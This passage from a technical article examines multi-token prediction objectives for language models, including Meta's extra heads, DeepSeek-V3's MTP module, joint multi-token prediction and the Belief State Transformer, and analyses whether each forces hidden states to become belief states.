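That makes six hard terms in the loss with three heads, or $n(n+1)/2$ with $n$ heads. A transition without consequences contributes only $n$ terms, so the choice point gets $(n+1)/2$ times as much weight. This ratio is 2 with three heads and 2.5 with four.

The count is correct, but it doesn't measure how much training improves. Only one of the six terms, A predicted from 5, trains the next-token head, and the other five can help it only through the trunk. Hard terms also help only if the model can learn to predict them. In the two-bit texts, the first bit is a choice point by this count, because it determines the second bit once the letter is known, and with two heads it accounts for three hard terms. All three are coin tosses, so no change to the model can reduce their expected loss. The argument is strongest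 when the context contains the answer but finding it takes a long computation, because then several heads train the trunk to do the same computation.

Gloeckle and colleagues give an example in which information about a later word makes the next one easier to predict. A German sentence by Hölderlin ends in the verb "genügen", which requires the dative case and so determines the endings in the phrase just before it, "meiner durstenden Seele". Those endings are easier to predict if the trunk already contains information about the verb.

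### The mutual-information argument

The other argument uses information theory. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it, both given the text so far. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average loss of a perfect predictor of $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is what remains of it if the predictor also knows $Y$. The difference between them is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much the two tokens reveal about each other. Next-token training has the target $H(X)$, which splits into two parts:

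$$H(X) = I(X;Y) + H(X \mid Y)$$

A second head adds $H(Y)$ to the target. Because $H(Y)$ contains the same mutual information, that term now appears twice:

$$H(X) + H(Y) = 2\,I(X;Y) + H(X \mid Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

Gloeckle and colleagues discard $H(Y \mid X)$ because it appears again as the next-token loss one position later. This leaves the next-token target with the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ counted twice. They conclude that two heads make a model more accurate on tokens that matter for the rest of the text.

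The equations are right, but discarding the last term exaggerates the effect. The two-head loss also includes that term at the next position, so over a long text it amounts to a second copy of the whole next-token loss. If we keep it, each position contributes $2H(X \mid Y) + 3I(X;Y)$, and the weight of the mutual information relative to $H(X \mid Y)$ rises by half instead of doubling.

A bigger difficulty is that these entropies are properties of the text. Training can't change them, so giving one of them more weight does not by itself produce a gradient. Gloeckle and colleagues recognise this and derive a version for the model's actual losses in an appendix. There, the mutual information becomes

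$$I_{p\|q}(X;Y) = D(p \,\|\, q_X \otimes q_Y) - D(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $p$ is the true joint distribution, $q$ is the model's, and $q_X \otimes q_Y$ multiplies the model's two marginals as if the tokens were independent. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong distribution. They suggest that a small value means the model has exploited the connection between the tokens.

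The two-bit example contradicts that reading. After AN, the true continuations are 00 and 11. A model that matches this distribution has $D(p \,\|\, q) = 0$ and $D(p \,\|\, q_X \otimes q_Y) = 0.69$, so its relative mutual information is 0.69. A model that wrongly treats the bits as independent has 0.69 for both divergences, so its relative mutual information is lower, at zero. The loss of the two heads at N is 1.39 for both models.

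The additional head still encourages the trunk to compute features for $Y$ one position early, as Gloeckle and colleagues also say, provided that those features change the marginal distribution of $Y$.

### Tests on names and polynomials

Gloeckle and colleagues trained small models on two controlled tasks to test whether extra heads change what a model learns. One task measures induction, the ability to continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier. For example, if "AB" has appeared and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B". They trained models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on children's stories. In 100 test stories, they replaced the characters' names with random two-token names, so a model could infer a name's second token only from an earlier mention. They then measured how often models predicted that token correctly when a name reappeared.

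Up to 30 million parameters, models trained with two heads did far better, and some next-token models learned practically no induction. At 100 million parameters the advantage had disappeared, and beyond that size the extra head lowered scores somewhat on this test. When Gloeckle and colleagues trained on a mix of nine parts books to one part children's stories, the advantage disappeared at all but the two smallest sizes. So the extra head helped small models learn induction, which next-token training also teaches when the model is larger or the text is richer. The researchers ran each configuration only twice and used the test score to decide when to stop training.

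The pattern makes induction an unlikely explanation for Meta's gains on programming benchmarks, which appeared mainly in the larger models. Gloeckle and colleagues conjecture that those gains come from more advanced in-context reasoning.

The other task is polynomial arithmetic. The coefficients run from 0 to 6 and wrap around at 7, and any power from $X^5$ upwards counts as zero. For example, $(3 + 5X)(2 + 4X) = 6 + 22X + 20X^2$, which becomes $6 + X + 6X^2$. An expression combines negation, addition, multiplication and composition, in which one polynomial replaces the variable of another. The model must output the coefficients of the result. Training expressions had one to five operations. The test also included longer ones, with 2,000 expressions for each length.

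Extra heads raised accuracy at every length, including lengths absent from training, although accuracy on those stayed low. Replacing the next-token loss with the multi-token loss helped more than increasing the model from 30 to 100 million parameters. To test whether multi-token training teaches a model to start computing the answer early, Gloeckle and colleagues inserted five or ten meaningless pause tokens between the question and the answer, which allowed every model more computation before answering. The advantage of the multi-token models did not clearly grow or shrink, so the test did not support that explanation.

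In both tasks, the context fully determines the scored tokens. A name has one correct second token, and an expression has one correct list of coefficients. The marginal predictions therefore contain the whole answer, and the gap in Theorem 4 does not arise. The tests support the claim that extra heads can make a hard computation easier to learn, but they don't cover cases where the future tokens are random and depend on one another.

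### Gradient coupling and illegal shortcuts

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) make a more theoretical case for extra heads by analysing how hidden states move during training. In their model, each later prediction passes through its own transition layer and then through a shared output head. If two different texts have the same token $k$ places ahead, their hidden states have the same target and receive the error signal through the same layers. Zhong and colleagues argue that this pulls the two states together, even if the next tokens differ. Next-token training has this effect mainly on texts with the same next token.

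If $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two hidden states, the squared distance between them changes at approximately the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\tau} \|\Delta h\|^2 \approx -2\eta\, \Delta h^{\top} K S\, \Delta h$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $\eta$ the learning rate. The matrix $K$, called the neural tangent kernel, describes how parameter updates move the hidden states, and $S$ describes how the loss curves as a hidden state changes. When the right-hand side is negative, the states approach each other. On this account, texts that lead to the same future gradually come to share a representation, as they would in a compact belief state.

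The derivation makes strong assumptions: the network is approximately linear in its parameters throughout training, the two hidden states are already close, and the transition layer preserves every direction of difference. Zhong and colleagues note that the linear approximation may not capture the training of large transformers. Even under these assumptions, their proof establishes slightly less than their lemma claims. It shows that the states converge when distance is measured with $S$, but the product $KS$ can still increase the ordinary distance for some differences.

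They also identify a drawback. If two texts share a later token, training on one text can raise the score of its next token after the other text, where that token may be impossible. They call the result a structural hallucination and the impossible step an illegal shortcut. Their proof assumes that the gradients from the two texts align, so it shows more about which conditions produce the effect than about how often those conditions hold.

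A linear model with five states shows the effect. The only permitted routes are A→C→E and B→D→E. Trained on single steps, the model gives A→C a score of 4.69 and each impossible step from A a score of −4.49. When it must also predict the state two steps ahead, the score of A→D rises to −3.19, against −4.18 for the other impossible steps from A. D leads to E just as C does, so moving towards D helps to predict E. After softmax, the probability of A→D roughly triples, from 0.0001 to 0.0003.

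Zhong and colleagues then trained six-layer transformers to find routes in graphs of 100 nodes, some random and some resembling street networks. They compared the last-layer vectors for pairs of texts that had different next tokens but the same token two places ahead. In the random graph, the cosine similarity of these pairs (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) exceeded that of random pairs by 0.027 after next-token training and by 0.210 after training to predict one extra token as well.

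A further comparison of the hidden states tests whether, for pairs of routes to the same goal, similarity rises only when the two routes have also reached the same position. The result is mixed.

| Hidden-state similarity, same goal | Next token only | Three extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random graph, same position | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Random graph, different positions | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Street graph, same position | 0.22 | 0.32 |
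| Street graph, different positions | 0.09 | 0.12 |

In the street graph, the similarity grew mostly where it should. In the random graph, it grew even more for routes at different positions, which a navigator has to distinguish. Zhong and colleagues call the increases in the control conditions minor, but this one, from 0.11 to 0.30, is larger than the increase they count as a success. They also report more consistent hidden states in models trained on Manhattan taxi routes.

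With three extra tokens, the average probability of an illegal shortcut also rose from 0.000027 to 0.000104 in the random graph, and the total probability of legal steps fell from 0.995 to 0.985. These changes are small per step, but a single illegal step makes the whole route invalid. In a harder version of the task, with only half of the start and goal pairs in the training data, success in the random graph was 91.8 per cent for next-token training, 92.0 with one extra token and 87.7 with three. In the street graph, the figures were 96.2, 97.1 and 95.7.

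The gradient argument is compatible with Theorem 4, because Zhong and colleagues describe the direction in which training tends to move the hidden states, while the theorem concerns what remains possible once every head is perfect. When texts with different futures also differ in the marginal probability of a token that an extra head predicts, training that head can push the model to record the difference. If the marginals agree for every token the heads predict, recording the difference does not lower the loss.

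The pull that Zhong and colleagues describe moves hidden states towards a minimal state by merging texts, whereas a sufficient state must keep texts apart whenever their futures differ. The two conflict at N in the two-bit example. AN and BN give each head the same targets on average, so the pull draws their hidden states together, although a belief state must distinguish them. The loss would favour keeping them apart if the second head received only the true first bit and the hidden state at N, because it could then predict the second bit only if that state recorded whether the text began with A or B.

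## Predicting several tokens jointly: DeepSeek-V3 and joint multi-token prediction

Separate heads miss dependence between future tokens because each head predicts its token without access to the others. One remedy is to give each predictor the true future tokens that come before its target. In the two-bit example, the predictor of the second bit then receives the first bit. Likewise, the predictor of the word after "New" receives "New". DeepSeek-V3 and the joint multi-token prediction of Ahn and colleagues both do this, but they differ in how the earlier text reaches the predictor. That difference determines whether $h_t$ has to be a belief state.

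### The DeepSeek-V3 module

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (DeepSeek, 2024). Its trunk has 61 layers, and each hidden state has 7,168 numbers. DeepSeek places $D$ modules in sequence above the trunk, where $D$ is the horizon. Module $k$ predicts the token $k+1$ places ahead, in three steps.

The first step joins two vectors. One is the vector for position $t$ from the previous depth, $h_t^{k-1}$, which for the first module is the trunk's hidden state $h_t$. The other is the embedding of the true token $x_{t+k}$, that is, the vector the model uses for that token at its input. A matrix $M_k$ projects the pair, 14,336 numbers long, back to 7,168:

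$$g_t^k = M_k\,[\,\text{RMSNorm}(h_t^{k-1})\,;\ \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Emb}(x_{t+k}))\,]$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, so neither half swamps the other merely by having larger numbers. In the second step, a transformer block processes the combined vectors of all positions:

$$(h_1^k, \ldots, h_{T-k}^k) = \text{TRM}_k(g_1^k, \ldots, g_{T-k}^k)$$

The block includes attention, so $h_t^k$ can draw on $g_1^k, \ldots, g_t^k$. In the last step, the output head turns the result into probabilities:

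$$P(x_{t+k+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t+k}) = \text{OutHead}(h_t^k)$$

The modules share this head and the embedding table with the main model. In "She moved to New York", the first module combines the hidden state at "to" with the embedding of "New" and predicts "York". A second module would combine the first module's output at "to" with the embedding of "York" and predict the word after "York".

The extra loss is the average of the modules' cross-entropy losses, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

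$$L_{\text{MTP}} = \frac{\lambda}{D} \sum_{k=1}^{D} L^k$$

DeepSeek trained the released model with $D = 1$, so the chain has one module and the horizon is one. Hu and colleagues describe the same setting as predicting the next two tokens because they include the next token in the count. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion, dropping when the learning rate began to fall. Meta's design gives every extra head the same weight as the next-token head throughout training.

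DeepSeek's reasons for the extra loss are that it provides more training signal per token, which may make better use of the data, and that it may lead the model to prepare its representations in advance for later tokens. The chain resembles EAGLE, an earlier method for generating text faster, but DeepSeek says its primary aim is to improve the main model. It reports that the extra loss raised scores on most benchmarks in smaller trial models. After training, users can discard the module or keep it to draft tokens.

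### What the true token in between adds

For two tokens, the chain rule reads

$$P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)\; P(x_{t+2} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t, x_{t+1}).$$

The main head supplies the first factor. The DeepSeek-V3 module can supply the second because it receives $x_{t+1}$, which a separate head in Meta's design does not. After "She moved to", the module can give nearly all the probability to "York" if the next word is "New", and to "Angeles" if the next word is "Los". The product then gives "New Angeles" almost no probability. With more modules, the same construction extends to longer sequences and can in principle represent any dependence among the predicted tokens.

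In the two-bit example, where the bits match after A and differ after B, the minimum combined loss at N is 1.39 with separate heads and 0.69 with the chain. The first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the opening letter and the first bit together determine the second.

However, the second factor is also an ordinary next-token probability. The main model predicts the same token from the same text one position later, so the module has the same target distribution but changes how the model must compute it. In the main model, $x_{t+1}$ passes through all 61 layers, whereas in the module it enters only after the trunk and passes through a single block. If predicting $x_{t+2}$ takes a long computation that does not depend on $x_{t+1}$, the trunk must therefore do most of it before $x_{t+1}$ enters. This is plausibly what DeepSeek means by preparing representations in advance. The module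 does little to encourage this preparation when $x_{t+2}$ is easy to predict from $x_{t+1}$ alone. For example, "York" follows "New" so often that the module could predict it fairly well from just the embedding of "New".

### The route around the hidden state

The chain would force $h_2$, the hidden state at N, to record A or B if the module had no other source for the letter. But its block attends to earlier positions. Neither DeepSeek nor Ahn and colleagues work through the two-bit example, but the equations are enough to construct a model with the lowest possible loss and an incomplete hidden state at N:

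1. At the opening letter, the trunk outputs one vector for A and another for B. The output head predicts N from either.
2. At N, the trunk outputs the same vector for AN and BN. The output head gives each value of the first bit a probability of 1/2.
3. The module joins the hidden state at the opening letter with the embedding of N, and the hidden state at N with the embedding of the true first bit.
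4. At N, the module's attention reads A or B from the combined vector of the first position. The rest of the block compares the letter with the first bit and predicts the second bit with certainty.

Every prediction is correct, but $h_2$ is not a belief state because it is the same for two prefixes with different futures. Theorem 4 of Hu and colleagues concerns heads that receive no intervening tokens, so it does not cover this design. The construction shows that adding those tokens does not guarantee a belief state when the predictor can still attend to earlier positions.

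This objective still requires slightly more of the trunk than next-token training does, because the trunk must keep the letter in $h_1$ or $h_2$, whereas next-token training lets it drop the letter from both. This requirement disappears if any token comes before the letter, such as a start-of-text marker. The module then pairs the hidden state at that token with the letter's embedding, and its attention can retrieve the letter from there without the trunk's help. The trunk must retain only what one transformer block cannot recompute from the earlier tokens.

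Ahn and colleagues likewise object, in general terms, that predictions in DeepSeek-V3 depend on the entire history of hidden states and input tokens, so the model can rely on the extra layers and context instead of storing everything in $h_t$. This need not be a defect if the main goal is a better language model. A module that looks up "Maria" at the top of a letter predicts the name just as well as one that finds it in $h_t$. The objection matters if the extra loss is meant to make the hidden state complete.

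### One hidden state as the only link to the past

In joint multi-token prediction (JTP), Ahn and colleagues keep the true future tokens and remove the predictor's access to earlier positions. The loss is the next-token loss plus a weighted average over $D$ further tokens, where $D$ is again the horizon:

$$L_{\text{JTP}} = L_{\text{next}} + \frac{\lambda}{D} \sum_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{D} -\log p(x_{t+1+i} \mid h_t, x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+i})$$

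(Their version also divides both parts by the length of the text.) The probability in the second part comes from a small module called Fetch. It first adds a scaled copy of the hidden state to the embedding of each supplied token,

$$u_t^{(j)} = \gamma h_t + \text{Emb}(x_{t+j}), \qquad j = 0, 1, \ldots, D,$$

and then runs one layer of self-attention over the results:

$$\text{Fetch}_j(h_t) = h_t + \text{SelfAttn}(u_t^{(0)}, \ldots, u_t^{(j)})$$

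An output head predicts $x_{t+j+1}$ from $\text{Fetch}_j(h_t)$. The attention layer operates only over the supplied tokens. Its input vectors all contain the same $h_t$, and none contains a hidden state from an earlier position. Next-token prediction uses the same attention layer, but its only input is then $u_t^{(0)}$, so the layer reduces to a linear map.

The module is deliberately weak. Ahn and colleagues worry that a predictor given the true tokens would rely on them and revert to ordinary next-token prediction, which it could do if those tokens went through the full transformer. Fetch has one attention layer, so it can combine the tokens with what $h_t$ contains but cannot do much computation of its own. This means $h_t$ has to hold the relevant information in a form that is easy to read, which the definition of a belief state does not require.

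### A belief state for a short window

The paper's abstract implies a proof that JTP "achieves a short-horizon belief state representation", but the text supports this with a brief argument, and its only numbered theorem is about computing cost. The claim can still be proved in a few lines, using the idea that Ahn and colleagues sketch.

Suppose that all the predictions are exact, and write $q_j$ for the probabilities that the model computes from $\text{Fetch}_j$, or from the next-token head when $j = 0$. By the chain rule,

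$$P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+D+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \prod_{j=0}^{D} q_j(x_{t+j+1} \mid h_t, x_t, \ldots, x_{t+j}).$$

The right-hand side depends on the text before position $t$ only through $h_t$. A sampler can therefore draw $x_{t+1}$ from the next-token head, pass it to Fetch, draw $x_{t+2}$, and continue until it has $D+1$ tokens with the correct joint distribution. The procedure is the same for every prefix, as the definition by Hu and colleagues requires. So $h_t$ has the property of a belief state, but only for the next $D+1$ tokens.

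The current token, $x_t$, also appears on the right-hand side because Fetch receives its embedding as $u_t^{(0)}$. The guarantee therefore applies to the hidden state and the current token together. In the two-bit example, $h_1$ could omit whether the opening letter was A or B, since Fetch gets the letter anyway. This rarely matters, because a sampler that has $h_t$ will usually have the last token too.

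At N, the current token doesn't help predict the second bit. Fetch has to predict that bit from $h_2$, the token N and the true first bit, so a horizon of one is enough to force $h_2$ to carry the information needed. The lowest possible losses on the second bit, predicted from N, for the three designs are:

| Design | What the predictor receives | Loss if $h_2$ records A or B | Loss if $h_2$ does not |
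| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate heads | Hidden states at the letter and at N | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 module | The same hidden states, N and the first bit | 0 | 0 |
| JTP | Hidden state at N, N and the first bit | 0 | 0.69 |

Only JTP penalises the incomplete state, because its predictor receives the first bit and cannot access earlier positions. Both conditions are necessary. The letter does not help predict the second bit unless the first is known, and a predictor with access to earlier positions could find the letter there instead of in the state. Ahn and colleagues also report that JTP solved path-star graphs on which the other two designs failed.

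### Beyond the window

The seven-bit language of Ahn and colleagues, in which the fourth bit determines whether the last three repeat or flip the first three, shows how the requirement grows with the horizon. After three bits, a model with a horizon of one must predict the fourth and fifth bits jointly, for which it needs the first bit but not the second or third. A horizon of two adds the second bit to what it needs, and a horizon of three adds the third. (The third bit is also the current token, so Fetch would receive it in any case.)

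The guarantee does not extend past the window. For example, suppose the two-bit texts had a second neutral token, so that they began ANN or BNN. At the first N, a horizon of one covers the second N and the first bit. Their joint distribution is the same after A and B, so the hidden state can drop the letter without increasing the loss. At the second N, the window includes both bits, so the hidden state must contain the letter to predict them jointly.

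In a recurrent network, all the earlier states would also have to meet the requirement at the second N. In a transformer they don't, because attention at the second N can retrieve the letter. A transformer's states can therefore all be short-horizon belief states without being full belief states. Ahn and colleagues tested horizons of one, two and four on ordinary text. Even a horizon of four covers just five tokens, so in the letter to Maria, $h_t$ would have to contain the name only within a few words of the closing line.

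If the horizon reached the end of the text from every position, the guarantee would cover the whole future. Theorem 4.1 of Ahn and colleagues bears on how far one could go in that direction. For a text of $T$ tokens and a trunk of $L$ layers, it puts the computation at

$$O(T^2 L + T D^2).$$

The first term comes from running the trunk once. The second comes from Fetch, which attends over at most $D+1$ vectors for each of its predictions at each position. This extra computation gives the hidden states on the order of $TD$ error signals instead of $T$. The second term is small compared with the first as long as $D$ is well below $\sqrt{TL}$, but it grows as $T^3$ when $D = T$, which a guarantee for the whole future would require.

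The formula leaves out constants, including a large one for scoring every token in the vocabulary at each extra prediction. In a model like Meta's 7-billion-parameter one, the output matrix has 131 million entries, or nearly 2 per cent of all parameters. By this rough count, scoring alone would add about 15 per cent to the computation at a horizon of eight. Fetch stays small because all the extra predictions share it. In the six-layer models that Ahn and colleagues trained, JTP raised the number of parameters from 10.7 to 11.3 million at any horizon, while DeepSeek's design, which adds a new block for each token, reached 17.8 million at a horizon of eight.

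The guarantee also does not ensure that the state is minimal or that training will reach exact predictions. A model with limited capacity has to trade off the next-token loss against the extra loss, and the outcome depends on $\lambda$.

### Mixtures instead of a chain

A model can also represent dependence without supplying the tokens in between. The joint distribution of the next $n$ tokens is a table with $V^n$ entries, already about a billion for two tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. Basharin, Chertkov and Oseledets (2024), in *Faster Language Models with Better Multi-Token Prediction Using Tensor Decomposition*, point out that separate heads approximate this table by a single product of marginals, which in the language of tensors has rank one. They replace it with a weighted sum of $r$ such products:

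$$P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+n} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) \approx \sum_{\alpha=1}^{r} w_\alpha \prod_{s=1}^{n} P_\alpha^{(s)}(x_{t+s} \mid h_t)$$

After "She moved to", one product could put all its probability on "New York" and another on "Los Angeles", each with weight 1/2, and "New Angeles" would get no probability. Basharin and colleagues want faster generation, but their design also constrains the hidden state, because the weights and all the factors depend only on $h_t$. In the two-bit example, two products are enough to match the true distribution at N (00 and 11 after A, 01 and 10 after B), but a model can select the right pair only if $h_2$ encodes the letter.

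The number of products limits what the sum can express. With $r = 2$, a third equally likely city would force the model to blur two of them together. Grivas, Loconte and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits*, therefore consider a single mixture too restrictive. They replace its one hidden choice with a sequence or tree of them, which can capture more of the dependence at a given $r$. They also class modules like DeepSeek's as a faster form of token-by-token generation, because each module needs the previous token, whereas a mixture can produce all $n$ tokens at once.

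## The Belief State Transformer

Joint prediction makes the hidden state complete only for the few tokens inside its window. Hu and colleagues extend the guarantee to the end of the text by training a model in both directions. Their Belief State Transformer (BST) receives the beginning and end of a text and predicts the first and last tokens of the gap between them.

### Two encoders and two heads

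The forward encoder, $F$, is an ordinary transformer trunk that reads a prefix and outputs the hidden state $h_t = F(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$. A second transformer, the backward encoder $B$, reads a suffix from its last token to its first and outputs $\bar h_s = B(x_s, \ldots, x_T)$. Two output heads take only these two vectors as input. The next head, $\mathsf{T}_n$, predicts the token after the prefix, $x_{t+1}$, and the previous head, $\mathsf{T}_p$, predicts the token before the suffix, $x_{s-1}$.

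The loss adds up both predictions over all pairs of a prefix and a suffix:

$$L_{\text{BST}} = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ \sum_{s=t+2}^{T+1} \Big[ \log \mathsf{T}_n(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, \bar h_s) + \log \mathsf{T}_p(x_{s-1} \mid h_t, \bar h_s) \Big]$$

The prefix is empty when $t = 0$, and the suffix is empty when $s = T+1$. Because $s$ starts at $t+2$, at least one token always separates the prefix from the suffix. If exactly one token separates them, both heads predict it. Teoh and colleagues restate the loss in a form that also allows pairs with no gap, but the input would already contain both targets for those pairs.

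To generate text from a prompt, the model uses the next head with an empty suffix. The backward encoder's output for an empty suffix never changes, so it can be computed once and stored, and the encoder can be discarded. The BST then generates text like an ordinary transformer.

### Training on every pair

A text of $T$ tokens has $T(T+1)/2$ pairs, which comes to 32,896 for 256 tokens. Encoding each pair separately would be far too slow. But neither encoder sees the other's input, so $h_t$ is the same whichever suffix it is combined with, and the program can reuse it:

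1. Run each encoder once over the text and keep the vectors for all prefixes and all suffixes.
2. Apply the heads to every pair of stored vectors and compute the losses.
3. Run backward through the heads only, adding up the gradient for each stored vector.
4. Run backward through each encoder once, using those sums.

Meta's multi-token models save memory with a similar reordering. Without it, according to Hu and colleagues, BST training would take days instead of hours.

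In the talk *Belief state transformers*, Langford (2025), one of the model's developers, describes the added computation as a constant factor. For a text of $T$ tokens, attention already takes on the order of $T^2$ operations, the second encoder doubles that, and the heads add another term of order $T^2$. The description is correct for long texts, but the constant can be large because each prefix-suffix pair needs two sets of scores over the whole vocabulary, and a text of 4,096 tokens has 8.4 million pairs.

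In return, each text supplies on the order of $T^2$ error signals instead of $T$. Langford says this makes it possible to learn things that were previously unlearnable. However, the signals overlap heavily, since all 32,896 pairs come from the same 256 tokens. A later version of the model trains on 2 per cent of the pairs, and its developers report little effect on final performance.

The simplified code printed in the paper's appendix is worth checking against the definition of the loss before use. It leaves out pairs with an empty suffix, and it sets the previous head's target to the first token of the suffix, which is already part of the backward encoder's input.

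### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues states that in every BST that predicts perfectly, $h_t$ is a belief state for its prefix, whatever the distribution of texts. Theorems 3 and 4 concern only what some perfect predictors lack.

For the proof, suppose that for every prefix and suffix that can occur together, including the empty suffix,

$$\mathsf{T}_p(x_{s-1} \mid h_t, \bar h_s) = P(x_{s-1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t, x_s, \ldots, x_T).$$

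The definition of a belief state calls for a function $g$ that turns $h_t$ into continuations with the correct distribution. The following procedure does so, starting from the end of the text:

1. Combine $h_t$ with the vector for the empty suffix. The previous head gives $P(x_T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$. Draw $x_T$ from it.
2. Encode the drawn token with $B$ and combine the result with the same $h_t$. The previous head gives $P(x_{T-1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t, x_T)$. Draw $x_{T-1}$.
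3. Encode the two drawn tokens, draw $x_{T-2}$, and continue until $x_{t+1}$.

The chain rule works from right to left as well as from left to right:

$$P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} P(x_s \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t, x_{s+1}, \ldots, x_T)$$

Each draw uses exactly one of the factors on the right, so the whole continuation has the correct joint distribution. Every suffix drawn along the way can follow the prefix, so the procedure never needs a prediction outside the assumption. It uses only $h_t$, random numbers and the fixed functions $B$ and $\mathsf{T}_p$, and these are the same for every prefix. Therefore $h_t$ is a belief state. (The procedure must also know how many tokens to draw. If all texts have the same length, the position $t$ determines this.)

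The proof never uses the next head, and the next head alone would not be enough. Suppose the only texts are ACA and BCB. The token after the first letter is C whatever suffix the model receives, so merging the states for A and B does not raise the next head's loss. The previous head with an empty suffix must predict a final A after A and a final B after B, so merging the states raises its loss from 0 to 0.69.

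The same argument applies in reverse. The next head makes $\bar h_s$ a belief state about the past, because one can sample the earlier tokens from left to right, starting with an empty prefix.

### The two-bit example again

In the texts AN00, AN11, BN01 and BN10, the hidden state at N, $h_2$, can lose the opening letter without raising the loss of next-token training, separate heads or DeepSeek-V3's module. In a BST, the previous head faces two predictions at that position:

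| Suffix supplied | Target of the previous head | Loss if $h_2$ records A or B | Loss if $h_2$ does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Second bit | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Second bit | First bit | 0 | 0.69 |

Given the second bit, the first bit depends on the letter. The suffix does not reveal the letter, since each value of the second bit is equally common after A and B. The head can't attend to the opening position either, so $h_2$ has to encode the letter. The next-token head has the same target here and would also incur a loss of 0.69 without the letter.

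The BST's objective requires this information however far away the predicted token is. If the texts began ANN or BNN, joint prediction with a horizon of one would let the state at the first N omit the initial A or B. The BST also trains that state with the suffix that contains only the second bit, and the previous head must again predict the first bit, so the state must keep the initial letter. In the letter to Maria, a suffix can begin just after her name in the closing line, and the previous head must then predict "Maria" from a hidden state on the second page. A perfect BST therefore keeps the name in every hidden state between the greeting and the closing line, even though attention could retrieve it when needed.

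### What the guarantee assumes

A trained model's small prediction errors accumulate over a long continuation. If the previous head's loss averages 0.01 above the minimum per token, the excess adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will get close to the minimum. The Belief State Transformer solved path-star graphs on which models trained with next-token prediction fail, but it began to fail on the largest graph in a harder test by Teoh and colleagues.

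The proof requires correct predictions for all pairs that can occur. Training on a uniform random sample of pairs can still meet this requirement, because the sample has the same expected loss, up to scale, as the full set, although training is noisier. Leaving out a whole type of pair is more serious. Without the empty suffix, for example, the loss does not train the first draw to be correct, unless all texts end in the same marker, which then serves the same purpose. The guarantee also applies only within each training sequence. If a program cuts a novel into pieces of 256 tokens, the state need not contain information that matters only in a later piece.

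The theorem also assumes that one vector is large enough to hold the required information. In the BST's story-writing models, a hidden state has 768 numbers, which hold at most 12,288 bits when stored at 16 bits each. If a text opened with random tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and later repeated them, each token would take up about 10 bits, so the vector could hold at most about 1,230 of them. Real models use the numbers much less efficiently. When a text requires more information than the vector can hold, no encoder can meet the theorem's assumption, and training has to balance information about the distant future against information about the next token. The story-writing models' heads also share a small network of only three layers, so the vector must hold the information in a form that such a network can use.

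### Whether another objective could extract more

In their conclusion, Hu and colleagues call the belief state a maximal solution and argue that "no more complex objective can elicit more information". For an ideal state, this follows from the definition. If $h_t$ predicts the future as well as the full text does, nothing else in the text can improve the prediction.

The same is true of the full text, though, which can be obtained without training a model. The practical difficulty is fitting the information into one vector, in a usable form, with limited data and computation. Two objectives can both have belief states as their ideal solutions and still differ in how close training comes to them. The ideal hidden state under next-latent prediction is also provably a belief state, so the claim gives no reason to prefer the BST.

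The BST's loss also does not favour a minimal state. In the seven-bit language, a state that stores all four opening bits achieves the same loss as one that stores only the three bits of the coming ending. Both states already contain all the relevant information, so another objective could not add any, but it could remove irrelevant information from the first.

### Writing the middle of a story

Hu and colleagues tested the BST on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories written by a language model. They kept 2.7 million stories of at most 256 tokens, tokenized with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. The model received the first 50 tokens and the last 100 tokens of a story and had to generate the middle.

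The baseline was an ordinary transformer trained with fill-in-the-middle, a common method for completing a gap in text. This method places the suffix before the prefix, and the model continues from the end of the prefix. The model has to encode the whole input again for each new suffix, so the baseline trained on randomly chosen suffixes rather than all of them. Both models trained for about five hours on one GPU. The BST saw each story once in that time, while the faster baseline could go through the stories several times.

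The paper reports 80 million parameters for the BST and 85 million for the baseline, but the BST figure is hard to reconcile with the layer sizes in the appendix. A standard transformer layer of width 768 has about 7.1 million parameters, which gives the baseline's 12 layers the stated 85 million. The BST's two encoders of 8 layers each would then have about 113 million, and another table in the paper lists 114 million for the original BST's encoders on TinyStories. The BST may therefore have been about a third larger than its baseline.

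The BST searched for a good middle in 120 attempts:

1. Take the most promising partial story from a queue. At the start, the queue contains only the given prefix.
2. Extend it to full length, each time adding the token that the next head considers most probable, given the text so far and the suffix.
3. For every other possible token $x$ at each step, put the alternative partial story in the queue. Its priority is that of the current story times the probability of $x$ divided by the probability of the best token.
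4. After the last attempt, score all the completed stories and keep the best.

The score measures how well the given suffix fits the new middle:

$$\prod_{i=s}^{T} \mathsf{T}_n(x_i \mid h_{i-1}, \bar h_{i+1})$$

Here $s$ is the position where the suffix begins. Each factor is the probability of one suffix token, given all the tokens before and after it. If the middle breaks off mid-sentence, the first tokens of the suffix become improbable and the score falls.

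GPT-4 then compared the BST's story with the baseline's for 100 stories that neither model had been trained on. It made six comparisons per story, with the order of the pair shuffled, and chose the BST's version 64 per cent of the time (confidence interval 54 to 74 per cent). A split of 64 to 36 is a ratio of 1.8, although Langford describes the BST as winning "about a factor of three more often".

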